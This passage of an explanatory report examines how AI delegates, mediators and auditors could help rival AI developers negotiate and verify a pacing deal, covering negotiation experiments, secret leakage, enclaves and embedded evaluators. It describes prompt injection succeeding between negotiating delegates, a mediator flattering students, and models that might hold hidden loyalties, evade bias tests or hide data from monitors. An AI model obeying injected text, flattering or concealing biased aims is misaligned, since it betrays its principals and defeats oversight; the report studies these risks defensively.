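| Acting mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts did better than acting mediators on average, but the reported margins of error overlap. Much of the gap comes from the weaker models. With an acting mediator, Claude and both versions of Gemini scored 85 to 87 per cent, GPT-5.2 scored 76, Qwen 58 and GPT-4o 24. GPT-4o and Qwen often proposed rules that did not work, and they did not reliably delegate to a mediator even when the winning proposal was sound. Once users switched to better models, the two mechanisms were equally effective.

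Results can also be unequal when the average is high. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 114 per cent because other players paid it, while Claude scored 56 per cent because it was sometimes too generous. A contract between developers could similarly produce a large total gain but leave one of them with little of it.

The poor results for reputation are surprising because, in theory, a good enough record of past behaviour can sustain cooperation. The models did worse with the fuller record than with the simple one. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet. Tewolde and colleagues suggest the models may handle long histories badly. If so, giving an AI delegate more evidence of a rival's good conduct might not make it more willing to cooperate.

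The study ran each combination of models, game and mechanism only three times, so its averages are more reliable than the results of any single match-up. A larger limit is that software automatically carried out every mediator's move and every payment, and nobody can yet give a mediator that control over real developers. Repeating the game doesn't require such control, but no player in the experiment could win one round so decisively that later rounds stopped mattering.

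### What makes a delegate bargain well

Players in these games could do little except choose a move, but delegates also have to talk. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition run from MIT in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI delegates. All the delegates used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions. Each delegate negotiated with every other one over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

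Delegates instructed to be warm reached more deals in the tenancy and job negotiations, and so earned more points overall. However, their deals had slightly worse terms, while dominant delegates got better ones. For example, a warm delegate that earned 50 points per deal and reached a deal nine times in ten would average 45 points, while a tougher one that earned 60 points per deal but reached a deal only seven times in ten would average 42. A warm style should help more when failing to reach a deal does more harm, so it may be an advantage in talks where failure means a race.

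Vaccaro and colleagues also found that two tactics specific to AI were effective. In chain-of-thought prompting, the delegate reasons through the situation in writing before it replies. In prompt injection, one delegate's message contains text that the other delegate's model treats as an instruction. The winning entry combined ordinary negotiation preparation with methods specific to AI.

The Program on Negotiation (2025), a research group based at Harvard, reported preliminary results in a conference programme. People who negotiated with a chatbot that had no special instructions were more satisfied than those who negotiated with a person, but the chatbot got worse terms for its own side. Telling it to be both warm and dominant improved both the other party's satisfaction and the chatbot's terms. A developer that judged its AI negotiator by how smoothly talks went could therefore miss that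 the negotiator was conceding too much.

### When a new delegate changes the rules

Developers would also have to choose their delegates, and that choice can become part of the contest. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses a dataset of more than 580,000 decisions by 13 language models in bargaining, trade and persuasion games. It calculates what would happen if a regulator chose the rules that gave the fairest result, and two parties, Alice and Bob, then each chose the model that served them best.

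In one example, Alice gains from a model that nobody uses:

1. Four models are available. The regulator picks rules under which Alice expects 0.49 and Bob 0.50, which gives a fairness score of 1.00.
2. Alice releases a fifth model. Under the same rules she would now use it, and the fairness score would fall to 0.976.
3. The regulator avoids this by switching to different rules, under which fairness is 0.990.
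4. Neither side uses the new model under these rules, but Alice now expects 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

Shapira and colleagues repeated the calculation for more than 50,000 combinations of models and games. Adding a model often helped one party and hurt the other, and in about a third of those cases neither party used the added model. When the old rules stayed in place, the regulator's own measure of success got worse about 40 per cent of the time.

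The regulator in this calculation knows exactly how every model would perform and considers only fairness. An AI intermediary that adjusted its procedure to keep talks fair would be open to the same manipulation. A leading developer could release a strong delegate just before the talks and get better terms without ever using it. Developers could guard against this by agreeing first on which delegates to permit.

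Madmon and Tennenholtz's position paper, *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, proposes mediation at this stage, using bargaining results from the same research programme. Without a mediator, the two parties, Alice and Bob, would choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet respectively, for a combined payoff of 0.073. A mediator that allowed only certain Gemini models would raise the combined payoff by 11.26 per cent. One that instead recommended pairs of models and rewarded the parties for following its advice would raise it by 29.6 per cent, and the rewards would cost about a tenth of the original payoff.

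These gains are calculations from recorded games, and nobody has tried the scheme with real parties. The gains also depended on the mediator excluding one old Gemini model, because allowing it created a second possible outcome that was worse than having no restriction. AI developers would find it hard to accept a rule that everyone must use one company's models if that company was part of the negotiation.

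### Keeping a secret under pressure

A developer's delegate may have to bargain without revealing the longest pause its managers would accept. *MAGPIE* (2025) measured how much private information language models leaked when they negotiated with each other. GPT-5 leaked the least, but it revealed 25.0 per cent of its private information even when told what was private, and 35.1 per cent when it had to work this out for itself. Explicit instructions helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 less, reducing their leaks by 5.4 and 4.1 percentage points. GPT-5 also judged what counted as a leak, which could have biased the comparison in its favour.

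Tests from 2026 pressure the delegate more deliberately. In one case from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), the delegate is selling a used car for $15,000 and must not reveal that the owner would accept $12,000, or even that there is a minimum. The buyer first asks for the seller's lowest price. *Loyal Agents* (2026) has a second model read the delegate's replies as an opponent would, looking for private facts it could use. The second model may count only what the replies reveal, not its own guesses.

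A delegate can also keep its limit secret and still agree to a bad deal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) counts disclosing a limit and accepting terms beyond it as separate failures. It also checks whether a delegate keeps using an old limit after its principal has changed it, which could easily happen if a developer's plans shift during the talks.

Offers can reveal a limit even if the delegate never mentions it. Suppose a delegate offers a pause of 2 weeks, then 4, then 5. Each increase is half the last, so the offers are approaching 6 weeks, and a rival can work out the limit after three rounds. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) tested a delegate that adds controlled randomness to its offers. Opponents became 43 to 50 per cent less accurate at inferring private limits, and the delegate still reached a deal in 90.4 per cent of negotiations.

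The method uses differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much an observer can learn. A number called ε sets its strength. Apart from a small allowance for failure, replacing one possible secret with another changes the probability of any series of offers by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.5, that factor is about 1.6. If a rival thought limits of 6 and 10 weeks equally likely before seeing the offers, it could then infer that one was at most about 1.6 times as likely as the other.

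Repeated negotiations weaken this protection. After ten rounds of talks about the same secret, each with ε = 0.5, the worst-case factor is e^5, or about 148. Developers that renegotiate a pacing agreement every few months would therefore need much stronger protection in each round than parties that negotiate only once. A mediator whose only output is a number of weeks can leak information in fewer ways than a delegate that talks freely with the other side.

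### Flattery

Forethought warned that a delegate might please its principal instead of serving its deeper interests. Bergen and Kraus measured a similar problem in their AI mediator for students. The mediator affirmed what the student had said in 36.6 per cent of its messages, compared with 18.9 per cent for human mediators, and several students found it too positive.

Students who talked with the AI mediator also seemed to become less flexible. Afterward, they rated the disputed issues as 0.20 points more important on average, while students who had talked with a person rated them as 0.36 points less important. The groups were small, and the experiment cannot show that flattery caused the difference. But a mediator that hardened each side's position before the talks would make a deal less likely.

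Bergen and Kraus then told the system to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask how realistic the student's hopes were. A second module checks each message before it goes out, and they made it much stricter. It had originally rejected only 2.6 per cent of messages, because each compliment looked harmless on its own. In a new group of 22 students, affirming messages fell to 16.8 per cent.

So designers can reduce obvious flattery with fairly simple instructions. The improved mediator's candour may have weakened its effect on students' trust, since the rise was no longer statistically significant, but the sample was too small to be sure. A delegate's over-optimistic forecasts would also be harder to spot than compliments.

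### Manipulation and unstable results

Prompt injection succeeded in the MIT competition, which shows that a delegate can lose because it obeys its opponent. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* tests for this by inserting an instruction into the negotiation. A delegate fails if it then discloses a protected fact about its principal's identity, or if, on its next turn, it accepts a deal that needed the principal's approval. In the second case, a developer's delegate could agree to an eight-week pause without its approval because a rival's message told it to.

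GPT-4o-mini is a small model, so the competition is weak evidence about how often a frontier model would be fooled. Developers can also limit the damage by letting only the managers accept a deal. An injected instruction then cannot bind the company, although it could still lead the delegate to reveal information or recommend bad terms.

Language models also give different results when they repeat the same negotiation. Vaccaro and colleagues found that each delegate typically needed 100 to 200 negotiations before the same delegate won at least 95 per cent of simulated competitions. In *CoopEval*, GPT-4o sometimes identified the best move but chose at random, on the grounds that this would keep it unpredictable.

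This variation matters more for a pacing deal than for thousands of supplier contracts, where good and bad results average out. A mediator that makes a serious mistake in one negotiation out of 50 would pass a test of three negotiations 94 per cent of the time, but a test of 200 would reveal at least one mistake 98 per cent of the time. Even a mediator that passed the longer test could make a serious mistake while mediating the pacing deal.

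### How far these tasks are from a race

The stakes in the experiments were small. Sellers in the jersey dispute earned $3.50 for taking part and could win up to $3 more, and the language models played only for points. The sellers had little reason to plan a clever lie or study the mediator's weaknesses, but a developer with billions of dollars at stake would have good reason to do both. The good results may be a poor guide to how a mediator would perform against someone determined to exploit it.

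The experiments also provide little evidence about whether parties would keep an agreement. The jersey dispute ended as soon as both sides accepted a deal, and neither had to carry it out. The repeated games in *CoopEval* lasted longer, but the payoffs stayed the same, whereas the relative strength of developers in a race keeps changing.

Most of the human participants were students or online workers, and the people who mediated the jersey dispute had no professional experience. Developers could hire skilled diplomats and lawyers, so beating novices is not enough to justify using an AI mediator. Developers also employ people whose job is to attack language models, and one of the developers may have trained the model that the mediator runs on. These experiments don't address whether such a model could have a hidden objective. But all the models tested are older than the ones developers had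 by late 2026, and newer ones may leak fewer secrets.

In the jersey dispute, nobody could check the buyer's claim that the wrong item had arrived, which the seller denied. The mediators did not need to, because a partial refund and a deleted review could satisfy both sides whoever was right. Developers cannot settle every dispute this way. If A suspects that B has secretly started a large training run, A will not learn from a calmer conversation and a well-chosen trade whether it is safe to keep holding back.

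## How could an AI auditor check a developer's secrets without leaking them?

If developer A suspects developer B of a secret training run, only evidence from inside B can show whether A is right, and B keeps that evidence next to its most valuable secrets. States face the same problem when they try to limit weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason such efforts seldom succeed.

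### When inspection reveals too much

In their model, one state might arm in secret and another might inspect it. A deal's transparency requirement is that inspectors must be likely enough to notice secret arming to deter it. Its security requirement is that the inspecting state must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal.

An example with invented numbers shows how demanding the first requirement can be. Suppose B can give up 1 point to do a month of secret work that has a 10 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough. Compared with having no deal, a breakthrough would leave B 50 points better off, and keeping the deal would leave it 10 points better off. If an auditor catches B, the deal ends. B then no longer gains by cheating once the auditor has at least a 33 per cent chance of catching a month of secret work. If the breakthrough is worth 100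 points instead of 50, the auditor needs an 89 per cent chance.

Power bills might be enough to check the easier target and reveal little else. To check the harder one, the auditor might have to read B's code. If A learned a training method through that inspection, and the method was worth more to A than the deal, no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers were most successful at limiting large warships, which spies could count without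 inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered arms that each side could monitor on its own.

The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, although that figure does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Other factors also influence arms control. Vaynman argues in a later book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead states that expected deception to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

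Frontier AI looks like a hard case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. They expect the trade-off to be severe when a forbidden activity resembles a permitted one and takes place near other secrets. A forbidden training run uses the same chips as a permitted one, and the developer keeps its code and models in the same buildings as those chips.

The model also implies that if inspection revealed only whether a side was complying, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. An AI auditor is meant to come close to that condition. However, the model assumes that inspectors sometimes miss a violation but never accuse an honest side, and no real auditor is that reliable.

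### An auditor that reads everything and reports little

Forethought has described in more detail the kind of auditor discussed earlier, which answers only agreed questions and then deletes what it has read. If A wanted to prove its compliance to B, the two would hire the auditor together. It would review all of A's data and ask for anything that seemed important and might be missing. Its report to both A and B would answer the agreed questions, rate the auditor's access, and describe any signs that someone had tried to distort its conclusions.

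The rating of access determines how much weight a clean report deserves. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A is cheating. If the auditor's access is good enough that it would miss only 10 per cent of secret runs, a clean report should lower B's estimate to about 2 per cent. If its access is so poor that it would miss 80 per cent, the estimate should fall only to 17 per cent.

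B could work out the size of A's largest run by asking about one threshold after another, as with repeated offers to a mediator. Before the audit begins, the parties would therefore have to fix the questions and how often the auditor may answer them.

Forethought thinks this auditor would be hard to build because the most useful versions must be very reliable. It suggests starting with easier jobs, such as showing investors that a company is viable without disclosing its detailed accounts, or confirming that a party to a lawsuit withheld only legally privileged documents. It also proposes building a prototype that tries to detect whether the computer environment it is inspecting is real or fake.

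### A language model as the trusted third party

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, describe a stricter version, which they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment. They introduce it with the millionaires' problem, a classic puzzle in cryptography. Two people want to know which of them is richer, but neither wants to reveal a fortune to the other. They could agree on four things:

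- a language model, such as Google's Gemma;
- a prompt that asks it to compare two numbers;
- the permitted inputs, in this case whole numbers of a fixed maximum size;
- the permitted outputs, which are only "first" and "second".

Each person enters a number, the model gives one of the two answers, and the environment erases the numbers. Developers could use the same arrangement with A's computing records as the input, a question about the size of A's training runs as the prompt, and "yes" and "no" as the only outputs. Restricting the outputs limits what the model can leak but does not ensure that its answer is correct. If A hid a misleading instruction in its records, the model might answer "no" when the truth was "yes".

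For people to trust the environment, it needs three properties. It must be stateless, meaning the model keeps nothing from one use to the next. Data must enter and leave only by agreed routes, and users must be able to verify this. The model must also be trustworthy and capable enough for the task. Shumailov and colleagues say all three are only partly achievable. To show what full success might look like, they imagine a model built directly into a chip. The parties would compare an X-ray of the chip with its blueprints, place the chip in a cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power after each use to wipe its memory.

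Cryptographers already have methods for computing an answer from secret data without a trusted third party. The table compares the two main methods with a trusted model.

| Method | What it does | What the parties rely on | Where it struggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-party computation | Several parties compute a result from data that each keeps secret | Mathematical assumptions, or enough parties that do not collude | Large or loosely defined tasks |
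| Zero-knowledge proof | One party proves a claim without revealing the evidence | Mathematical assumptions | Large or loosely defined tasks |
| Trusted model | A model reads everyone's data and gives a permitted answer | The model and the environment around it | Small, exact tasks |

Suppose two companies want to count how many of five customer age groups they both target. Each writes a 1 for a group it targets and a 0 for any other. A circuit counts the groups marked 1 on both lists. In multi-party computation, one company encrypts every step of the circuit. The other obtains keys that match its own list, without showing that list to the first company, and runs the encrypted circuit. The companies learn only the total.

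The work required grows with the size of the circuit. A small circuit would be enough to check that a few declared numbers add up to less than an agreed limit. But nobody can write a circuit of practical size that determines whether a run described as safety research is really product development, because the evidence consists of code, plans and messages. A language model can at least attempt to answer that question, though without a mathematical guarantee.

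Models can also fail at exact tasks that are easy for ordinary software. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check that no two connected points in a coloured network had the same colour. Across a thousand random networks, it was right only 35 per cent of the time and recognised 14 per cent of the correct colourings. An auditor with that record would reject 86 per cent of compliant developers. The model did better when it wrote a program to do the check, and models in late 2026 are much stronger. A sensible audit would still use ordinary code or cryptography for sums and comparisons, and a language model only for evidence that requires interpretation.

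### Sealed hardware and its limits

Erasing data and restricting outputs protect A's secrets only if nobody can look inside the computer while the auditor works. Confidential computing is the main existing technology for preventing such access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how it protects AI models and their users' data. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed region of a processor. The hardware prevents even the computer's operating system from reading the enclave's memory, and it disables debugging tools that could expose the running program.

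The hardware also provides attestation, which is evidence of which program is running inside. It calculates a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters any part of the program, and signs the hash with a secret key. A and B can compare this hash with the hash of the program they approved. They still have to trust that the hardware measures the program correctly and that nobody has stolen the key.

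Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, would in principle remove the need for a sealed region. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models require.

Early in 2025, Shumailov and colleagues listed several limits of the available hardware. Enclaves were often too small and awkward to manage. AI models mostly run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, and Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs did not keep data in their memory confidential the way CPUs (ordinary processors) could. Operators had to isolate the GPUs physically and turn them off and on again to clear them. Full attestation also required the owner to disclose all the code, which is a problem if the code is secret. An attacker could sometimes infer secrets by timing an enclave's calculations or measuring its power use, for example.

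Better GPUs could solve some of these problems, but rivals would still have to trust whoever made them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey from the same year, which found that no single technique for verifying that a chip wasn't tampered with during design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Software updates can't repair such tampering either. This matters most between states, since a Chinese developer would have little reason to rely on a seal designed by an American company, or vice versa.

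### A working prototype and its cost

Researchers at the University of Cambridge have built part of such a system. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use an enclave to test a model without showing the model to the auditor or the test questions to the developer. Keeping the questions secret stops the developer from training its model on them. An audit works as follows:

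1. The enclave starts, creates an encryption key and proves by attestation that it is running the approved program.
2. The developer sends its model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with its test.
3. The enclave runs the test and publishes the overall result in a public log, with the hashes of the model and the test.
4. When people later use the model, another enclave can prove that their answers come from the model with that hash.

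The team tried this with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, whereas the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests in an Amazon enclave, which used ordinary CPUs, and repeated the tests on unsealed hardware.

| | Enclave on a CPU | Ordinary CPU, same number of cores | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
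| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on a test of general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary CPU and about 48 times as much as the GPU. (In the paper's measurements, the ordinary CPU cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but the summary gives that ratio for the enclave.) An audit of 10 million tokens would take about 63 days and cost $580 in the enclave, compared with 14 hours and $12 on the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from using a CPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with sealed GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal amount. At the time, however, the sealed mode could not spread a model over several GPUs, which a frontier model needs.

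The cost would be trivial for a frontier developer. A more important limit is that the result proves only that a particular model got a particular score. It does not prove that the developer has no other model, which B would want to know before holding back its own research.

### Checking that nothing is missing

A full check therefore has to cover the developer's computing power as well as its models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how states could verify rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Their working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews, divides the task into three questions:

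- **Is the declaration true?** If A declares a training run, the auditor checks that A's chips really trained that model with that data and code. It might repeat a small part of the training and compare the results.
- **Does the declared work comply?** The auditor checks the work against the agreed rules, for example a limit on the size of a run or a required safety test.
- **Is anything undeclared?** The auditor has to account for the use of every known data centre and look for secret ones.

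To answer the third question, the auditor compares the computing work A's chips did with the work A declared. Suppose power meters indicate that the chips did 270,000 chip-days of work in a 30-day month, but A's declared runs account for only 210,000. The missing 60,000 could have kept 2,000 chips busy on a secret run all month. But power readings are imprecise and inefficient software can waste computing time, so a gap is a reason to ask further questions, not proof of cheating.

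Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips keep records of their own work | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
| Taps on the network | Devices compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
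| Power meters and other sensors | Physical measurements show how much work the chips did | Needs trusted computers to analyse the results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted signals reveal violations | Rivals cannot easily confirm the findings |

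Baker and colleagues believe that each layer could in time verify compliance on its own, and that together the layers would cover each other's weak points. The three technical layers will probably be possible to evade until engineers have built and attacked many more prototypes. The three that depend on people are ready sooner, but nobody knows how effective they would be. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets or concentrate power, so they would limit it to very large projects.

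Cankaya and colleagues have designed a network tap that does not require rivals to trust the same chip. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and record hashes of all the traffic, while the developer kept the traffic itself. An auditor could later choose some of the hashes and require the developer to send the matching data to a secure facility, where software would check it without showing it to the auditor. If the developer had changed the data, its hash would not match the recorded one.

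Each side can protect itself without trusting the other's equipment. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the developer a copy of everything sent to the auditor, so the developer can confirm that only hashes leave. The device rewrites unused parts of messages and alters their timing, because a developer could hide information in either.

The auditor could check a random sample of the developer's records instead of all of them. If the developer had misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, a sample of 3,200 would include at least one false record 96 per cent of the time. If it had misreported only 0.01 per cent, the same sample would include one just 27 per cent of the time. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting widespread misreporting than at detecting a few well-chosen false records.

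The device is only a design so far, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The device would make it hard to take the results of a secret run out of a data centre, but it would not directly prevent the run. It would also not help with data centres unknown to the auditor.

Every auditor in these proposals, human or artificial, sees only what someone gives it or what its own sensors record. Even an auditor that reads A's files perfectly will miss a project that A keeps somewhere else. Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one for years after the Gulf War, and Coe and Vaynman note that outsiders discovered them only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. A rule that treats refusal to cooperate as a violation, as in nuclear inspections, can deal with a developer that denies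 access to a known site, but it doesn't help inspectors find a site they have never heard of.

### How often an honest developer would be accused

An auditor that looks hard for cheating will sometimes accuse a compliant developer. Suppose it wrongly flags a compliant developer in 5 per cent of checks, it checks once a month, and its errors are independent. The developer's chance of passing all twelve checks in a year is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or 54 per cent, which leaves a 46 per cent chance of at least one false accusation. If two compliant developers are under audit, the probability that at least one is falsely accused during the year is 71 per cent. Reducing that probability to 5 per cent would require an error rate of about 0.2 per cent per check.

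Most accusations could be false even if the auditor is good at catching cheats. Suppose a developer cheats in 2 per cent of months, and the auditor catches 90 per cent of those cases but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest months. In 1,000 monthly checks, it would correctly flag 18 months and wrongly flag 49, so 27 per cent of its accusations would be right. A rival that resumed racing after every accusation would usually be punishing an honest developer.

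If a second auditor with the same error rates must also flag a developer before it is accused, 87 per cent of accusations are correct, and the yearly chance of falsely accusing either of two compliant developers falls from 71 to 6 per cent. The share of cheating caught also falls, from 90 to 81 per cent. This calculation assumes that the auditors make mistakes independently, but two copies of one language model reading the same ambiguous record would probably make the same mistake.

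Combining several layers of verification raises the same issue. If six independent layers each catch 30 per cent of violations and have a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, acting on any single alarm will catch 88 per cent of violations but also flag an honest developer in 26 per cent of checks. Requiring at least two layers to agree lowers these figures to 58 and 3 per cent. In the earlier example of secret work, a 58 per cent chance of detection would deter B if the breakthrough were worth 50 points, but not if it were worth 100.

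False alarms also bring back the security problem, because a developer that wants to show it did nothing wrong may have to open more of its records than the original agreement required. The agreement should therefore specify what further evidence an auditor can demand after a flag and who may see it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

People are already trying to do part of this job. Anthropic and OpenAI have let in outside teams since October 2026, and the terms of access show what developers are currently willing to let outsiders see, although these teams do not verify a deal between rivals.

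One reason to put auditors inside the companies is that they could check models during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. An auditor of a pacing deal would also have to be present during training, since a run that breaks the deal may never lead to a public release.

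Anthropic has given the testing organisation METR the widest access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

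OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks are narrower:

| Organisation | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models |
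| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers |

Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, or because it is technically infeasible to provide, but not because it is unfavourable.

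Apollo's terms on staff interviews are stricter. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Apollo that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This right resembles the rating of access in Forethought's sketch, and it lets readers distinguish a clean result from one limited by such restrictions.

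Critics say OpenAI has not provided the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

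Another weakness is independence, since the companies choose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, also runs a joint business group with the company. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should evaluate that developer.

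There are few results so far. SecureBio published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and METR had reviewed several such reports before embedding its staff. The OpenAI pilots began only in November, and no findings from them were public as of early December 2026. It is too soon to say whether embedded teams find more than outside ones, or whether they can keep secrets.

Reuters found that, in negotiations over access, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. This is the same trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, even though the evaluators don't work for a rival. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)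 lists information about computing power and training among the things it cannot publish, and a rival would need some of that information to check a pacing deal.

An AI auditor might get access to a developer's confidential records where people would not, because the parties could restrict its answers and delete its copy of the records. But it could not walk through a data centre or notice that an engineer seemed nervous. For a first pacing deal, developers could therefore use both human and AI auditors. A human team would confirm that the meters and records were genuine and complete, and a sealed program would read them and report to the rival only whether any run had exceeded the limit.

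## How could both sides check that the intermediary is honest?

Even if a sealed processor keeps developer A's secrets from developer B, A might worry that the model inside favours B. The intermediary would be auditable only if both developers could verify which model is running, how its makers trained it, what instructions and evidence it received, and why it ruled as it did.

### What attestation can prove

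Attestation identifies the program running in a sealed processor, but it settles only some of these points.

| What the parties want to know | What attestation can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is running | Its hash matches the one both sides approved | Whether the hardware can be trusted |
| How its makers trained it | Nothing, if the training took place elsewhere | Which data and goals shaped the model |
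| What instructions it received | The exact text | Whether the model interprets the text as the parties do |
| What evidence it saw | The exact files that went in | Whether the files are genuine and complete |
| Why it ruled as it did | That this model gave this answer to this evidence | The reasons for the answer |

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that, after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use their enclave's certificates to prove in court that the model driving the car had passed an audit. A developer could similarly prove that a ruling came from the approved model. But if the approved model is biased, its rulings will still carry valid certificates.

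The certificates also depend on whoever made the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. This makes the result more credible, but it also increases the risk of a leak because every machine holds the secrets. If each of three machines independently had a 2 per cent chance of a flaw that leaked data, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6 per cent.

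Without sealed hardware, the parties could still test the model from outside. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a check for customers who suspect that a provider has replaced the model they pay for with a cheaper one. The customer asks everyday questions that the model answers in one token (a word or part of a word), records how often each answer appears, and compares these frequencies with those from a copy it trusts. This might expose a crude substitution. However, a version altered to favour B only in disputes over training runs might answer everyday questions exactly as the original does.

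*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) explains that training is much harder to check than a finished model. A finished model consists of fixed numbers, called weights, so a hash can identify it. During training the weights keep changing, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with, and repeating a run does not normally reproduce the same model. Developers could save a snapshot at every step, but a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so 100,000 steps would fill 200,000 terabytes. Training records matter partly because someone could tamper with the training data to give a model a hidden loyalty.

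The parties would find it harder still to establish why the model ruled as it did. The model can explain its ruling, but a model that secretly favoured B could write a plausible explanation for a biased one. It would be more informative to test the model on a set of old disputes, with the real names removed and "A" and "B" assigned at random. A fair model should then side with B about half the time. The parties would need about 200 disputes to have a good chance of noticing a model that sided with B 60 per cent of the time. A biased model might still pass because it recognised the test, or because it favours B only when it sees B's real documents.

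### Who would supply the model?

The companies that make the most capable models would also be parties to the dispute. Shumailov and colleagues leave this problem open in their design for a trusted model environment. They assume that someone has already checked the model for known backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off), and note that no standard exists for who should run it. Developers have at least five options.

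**A rival's model.** A and B could use A's best model as the mediator, since it might analyse complicated evidence better than any alternative. But A would know its weaknesses, and B would have to trust A's account of how it was trained. The model might also favour A even if nobody intended it to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when one model grades another, it tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider or family, partly because it marks an answer as correct when it makes the same mistake. If A's delegate and the mediator both ran on A's models, the mediator might miss an error in the delegate's calculations because it would have made the same one.

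Both developers could download an **open-weight model** and examine it, test it and compute its hash for themselves. An open model also makes full attestation easier, but Shumailov and colleagues warn that open weights let an adversary prepare hostile inputs offline. If one carefully worded document in 10,000 would mislead the model, a developer that privately tested a million could expect to find about 100 that worked. With only 20 attempts on a closed model, it would have a 0.2 per cent chance of finding one.

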